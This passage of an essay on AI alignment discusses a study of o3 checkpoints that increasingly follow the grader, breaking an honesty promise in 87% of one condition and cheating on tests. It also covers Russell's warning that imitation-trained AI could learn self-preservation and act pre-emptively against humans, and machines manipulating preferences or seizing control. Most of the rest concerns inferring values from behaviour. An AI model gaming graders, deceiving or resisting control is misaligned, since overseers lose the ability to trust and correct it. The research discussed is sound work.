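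To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little across versions.

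In the most striking test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish its task only by breaking that promise. In each condition, the documents say that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
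|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is direct evidence against assuming a system will act on what it knows. The late version had just learned from thousands of documents that its developer's leadership wanted honesty, and usually broke the promise anyway. The 9% is almost as worrying, because anyone who tested the model only in that condition would have concluded that it was honest, when its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. This weakens Carlsmith's evidence from well-behaved assistants, since a model that follows the grader would also behave well in most tests.

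But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that finished chatbots behave this way. It covers only the tasks the researchers tried, mostly coding, where it's unusually obvious that the work is being scored. The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps just by making honesty more salient, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one party. The method also doesn't reveal whether a model pursues high marks for their own sake or as a means to something else.

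An optimist could also reply that developers choose the grader, and if it rewards the right things, a model that follows it will do the right things. That works as long as the grader is present and hard to fool, but Højmark and colleagues worry that this condition may not hold. More safety training might fix the problem, or it might only teach the model what graders look for in safety tests. Training can greatly change how strongly a model follows the grader. In their experiments, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

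### Russell in late 2026

Russell has never thought that imitating people would be enough, and in October 2026 he seemed to go further. After OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, he told The Information, "I think it's about time." The headline said that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible, so it sounds as if Russell, who invented the optimistic view, is giving up on it.

Russell called a narrower goal unattainable. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he was objecting to the belief that the only solution is to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what we want. He also objected to treating alignment as something you do once before leaving the system to run by itself. He said he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it.

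He had made nearly the same complaint three years earlier. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, he said the word "alignment" suggests that "we're gonna align the machine and the human and then off they go", which is "never going to happen in practice." He said machines would always have considerable uncertainty about what people want. His safety argument depends on that uncertainty, so he didn't present it as a reason for despair. The 2017 talk also called uncertainty "crucial", so the October remarks mostly repeat the part of his proposal that popular accounts leave out. The clearest change is in his vocabulary, since in 2017 he spoke of "the value alignment problem" without apparent regret.

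Russell's warning in November departs further from the tone of the TED talk. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reports his view that AI systems, because they learn from data people produce, could also learn self-preservation and take "pre-emptive" action against humans. The coffee robot of 2017 resisted being switched off only because of its fixed goal, whereas these systems could learn self-preservation directly from us.

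Russell argued in his 2023 talk that "imitation learning is not alignment," because a machine that imitates people may take on their goals as its own. Some goals, such as mitigating climate change, are the same whoever pursues them, and everyone is happy if a robot achieves them. Others, such as drinking a morning coffee, staying alive or becoming ruler of the universe, belong to the person who has them. When someone writes "I don't want to die," the kind of machine Russell proposed gets good evidence about what to protect. An imitator learns to say the same sentence, in which "I" may now refer to the machine.

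## The view that human values cannot be read from behaviour

Other people argue, against Russell's proposal, that a machine could watch us indefinitely and still not learn what we value. The popular version of this argument mixes three complaints: the same behaviour fits many different preferences, one person's values conflict and change, and different people want different things. Only the first, if completely right, would stop a machine from learning anything about anyone's values. The other two limit how much it could learn, or what it could do with the knowledge.

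### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the complaint about behaviour into a theorem. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her rewards into actions, biases and bad habits included. A machine sees only the actions. Suppose it has seen so many that it knows exactly what she would do in every situation. At least three explanations still fit:

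- She is rational. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she picks the action with the highest reward.
- She is perfectly perverse. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She is a creature of habit. She would do the same things whatever the rewards were, and she has no preferences at all.

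Watching a person for longer won't reveal her values, because different explanations of her behaviour can predict exactly the same actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if you pair it with the right planner, meaning a model of how she turns goals into actions. So whatever a machine does on her behalf, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

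The paper's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, doesn't help identify a person's values either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that just describes the behaviour. The three explanations above are barely longer than that minimum. The creature of habit explanation, for example, needs only a description of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore rewards. A realistic explanation is probably much longer, because it would have to include how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

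Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last point without proving it, but a simpler argument supports most of their objection. Reversing both parts of the true explanation, whatever it is, describes a person who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. So a machine can't use simplicity to work out whether you love your children or hate them.

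The driver on the coastal road is a simple example of this. After two coastal trips, the machine put the probability that she prefers the view at 94%, but only because it assumed that drivers take the road they prefer 80% of the time. If it had assumed 20%, meaning that drivers usually take the road they like less, the same two trips would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 6%. If it gives both figures equal probability, its estimate stays at 50% however often she drives along the coast.

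### Russell's reply

Russell answered this argument on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in October 2019. He imagined that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best possible moves. When Kasparov tried to look unhappy about winning, he smiled and jumped up and down instead. Russell accepted that this was logically possible, and compared it to an old idea of the philosopher Donald Davidson's, but he thought it made the word "preference" meaningless. If someone resigns every time he could win in one move, it makes no sense to say he wants to win. If you offer someone a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill and she takes the money, it would be "daft" to say she prefers the coal.

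Russell therefore assumes what he calls minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine can start with easy decisions and move on to harder ones, allowing for the limits of human thinking. In his TED talk, Russell used the example of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who lost to the program AlphaGo. He pointed out that Lee played losing moves because he couldn't work out the winning ones, not because he wanted to lose.

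Even a weak form of this assumption lets the machine infer the driver's preference. If it assigns a 99% probability to drivers usually taking the road they prefer, and 1% to the reverse, two coastal trips raise the probability that she likes the view to about 93%. More coastal trips raise it towards 99%.

Russell said that he and Armstrong don't "radically disagree", and he's right. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". They think a machine could learn a great deal if someone gave it a few assumptions about how people choose. They also think people must already share some of these assumptions, since we constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour plus a modest assumption that almost everyone accepts, such as minimal rationality.

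Assuming minimal rationality won't settle every case, though. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may have guessed from her opponent's confident play that his hand is even better, and be letting him win in order to seduce him. Her call is sensible either way, but the two explanations give her opposite goals. You could tell which is right by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but many important decisions have no simpler version to observe. A man of forty who saves nothing for his old age may not care about it, may lack willpower, or may not understand compound interest.

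### Modelling people's mistakes

How much a machine can learn in these harder cases depends on how well it models people's mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to check the machine's answer against. The simulated people had various biases, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control.

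Some of the biases made people's values easier to infer from their behaviour. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between the same two cars however much she cares about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. With four possible reward functions, watching the most short-sighted driver gave the machine about enough information to rule out two of them.

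To infer what a short-sighted person values, a machine has to take her short-sightedness into account. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning they make random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake. Chan and colleagues found that applying this assumption to someone with a systematic bias can be worse than ignoring that person's behaviour entirely. In one simulation, a person was too short-sighted to see a distant reward, so she went for a nearby one. The machine inferred that the nearby reward was about as good or better. When the machine assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree, it still often did much better than with the noise assumption.

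Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very slightly wrong model of the chooser can produce very large errors in the inferred preferences. This is compatible with the more reassuring result from Chan and colleagues, who report how well a model does on average, while Skalse and Abate ask what it can guarantee. A roughly correct model might be fine for recommending films, where an occasional terrible guess does little harm, but I would be much less comfortable using one to run a power grid.

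Later research has added assumptions to IRL but hasn't removed the need for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) is about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. Suppose the machine assumes only that her choices get better, so that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. It can then do well by predicting that she will repeat her last choice, but it can't learn how she ranks everything else. If she always watches thrillers, she may love them and hate other films, or she may like all films equally, so the machine can't tell what to offer her when there are no thrillers left. If it also assumes that she is noisily rational, it can learn from her occasional comedies and westerns how much she likes those too. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit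 that real people don't fit this stronger assumption.

Other work makes similar trades. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) adds targeted questions to demonstrations but still models the demonstrator as noisily rational. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one way to identify a person's rewards exactly is to know in advance some way of behaving that is worth zero to her, on average, in every situation. The same paper quotes researchers who credit inverse reinforcement learning with "great success" in predicting movements and guiding self-driving vehicles on unfamiliar roads, so the method can be useful even when it doesn't identify preferences exactly.

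*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader assumption called resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and thought. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. This looks more promising than listing biases one by one, and it excludes the perverse Kasparov because it assumes that people are trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely hard to apply.

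### Values that conflict and change

Even a perfect model of people's mistakes might not uncover one stable set of preferences. Melanie Mitchell pointed out in her Quanta Magazine column that people often act against their own values, and that values change over lifetimes and generations. A machine could model acting against one's values as another kind of mistake, but when values conflict, there may be no right answer for it to find.

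Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better. She doesn't think they are equally good either, because an extra $100 would break a tie but wouldn't settle this choice. A reward function has to give each option a number, which makes one better or the two equal. She still has to choose, and a machine that infers a preference from her choice will record one she doesn't have.

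A machine could avoid this by keeping separate scores for freedom and security and leaving some options unranked, though it wouldn't need to for many everyday decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade quality against cost when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, and that a single reward function can work well there. Russell's hotel-booking assistant makes decisions of this kind. They object to extending the method to an assistant that looks after someone's whole life.

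Such an assistant would also have to deal with changing preferences. Russell's uncertainty about durian isn't much of a problem, because he would presumably find out by trying some. It's harder when a person takes up an art form to become someone who appreciates it, or lowers her expectations because she lives under oppression. Her later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than her earlier ones, so the machine can't learn which preferences to serve by watching her.

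The machine may also change people's preferences itself. On the podcast, Russell said that social media algorithms learn to make people more predictable by gradually pushing their preferences to extremes. Whether or not real feeds do this, a machine that scores itself by satisfied preferences can score higher by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger, in which a robot would take control away from an irrational person because doing so would best serve that person's preferences.

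Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should follow standards for good assistance, which people would have to agree on, instead of just maximizing its user's preferences. It would admit uncertainty, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and let people's values develop without manipulating them. The need for such standards makes alignment harder than the popular claim suggests, but learning from behaviour isn't pointless, because the assistant would still have to learn what each user wants. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current methods for training language models still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

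Mitchell goes further and argues that human intelligence is bound up with our goals, our sense of self and our social and cultural surroundings. A generally intelligent machine would therefore have to develop its goals through its own upbringing, and engineers couldn't easily insert them. Without a better theory of intelligence, she writes, "we cannot even define the problem".

This argument is about giving goals to machines rather than reading them from people, and it looks weaker than it did in 2022. Language models did get something like a cultural upbringing from human writing, as Mitchell might have expected. But the models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please different parties suggest that developers can still give a model a narrow goal, and test for it, without a complete theory of intelligence.

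### People who want different things

The most common objection is the question "whose values?" In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* (April 2024), Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, wrote that there is no universal agreement on the good life, and that human nature "stubbornly resists the rationalization of the many into the one."

Russell thought this was a straw man, and Gardels published his reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knew of in the field wanted to put a single universal set of values into a machine. He thought a separate model for each person was feasible, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. He also said that a simple utilitarian AI, which adds up everyone's utilities and maximizes the total, "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe." An action that affected only Chinese people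 or only Americans would reflect the values of the group affected. When an action affects both groups, he said, someone has to make trade-offs, whether it's an AI, the UN or God.

This is a good answer to the charge that Russell wants one set of values for everyone, but it leaves out how the machine should make the trade-offs. Suppose Ann rates option X at 3 and option Y at 0, while Bob rates X at 0 and Y at 4. If the machine adds up the ratings, it picks Y by 4 to 3. If Ann's ratings are doubled, she still prefers X to Y and makes all the same choices, but X now wins by 6 to 4. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of rescaling unproblematic, which is true for one person, but when two people's ratings are added together, it can change which of them gets their way.

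You can't measure how strongly Ann feels from how consistently she chooses X, because the noisily rational model has a separate number for how reliably she acts on her preferences. If you double her ratings and halve that number, the model predicts the same choices with the same probabilities. You could put everyone's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make X and Y tie. That may be fair, but it gives someone who barely cares the same say as someone who cares a great deal, and you can't settle whether to do it by observing people. Once people know the rule, they may also have a reason to act as if they care more than they do.

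A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, has the same gap. If everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, people share the same beliefs, and the machine ranks one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, then the machine must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a fair judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone.

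Russell's reply contains a rule that doesn't come from adding up utilities. He told Gardels that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time." Most people would agree, but if utilities were simply added up, enough believers with strong enough preferences would outweigh you. Russell is therefore adding a moral judgement about which preferences may count.

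Developers already make choices like this. When companies train language models on human feedback, they pool different people's comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in people's rankings. If most of the people judging outputs don't notice antisemitic tropes, the minority who do can be outvoted. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths. He argues that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because people can be wrong, and that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

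Gabriel treats disagreement as a reason to do more work, but others conclude from it that alignment can't be solved. Loncar argues in *Artificial Superintelligence & Why the Alignment Problem Can't Be Solved* that alignment is "impossible when the people doing the alignment are not aligned." But the Ann and Bob problem arises only after the machine has learned what each of them wants, so it doesn't show that the machine can't learn their values. It also doesn't affect every decision. If we add an option Z that Ann and Bob both rate at −100, the machine will reject it whatever positive weights it gives their ratings. Russell made the same point when he told Gardels that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma."
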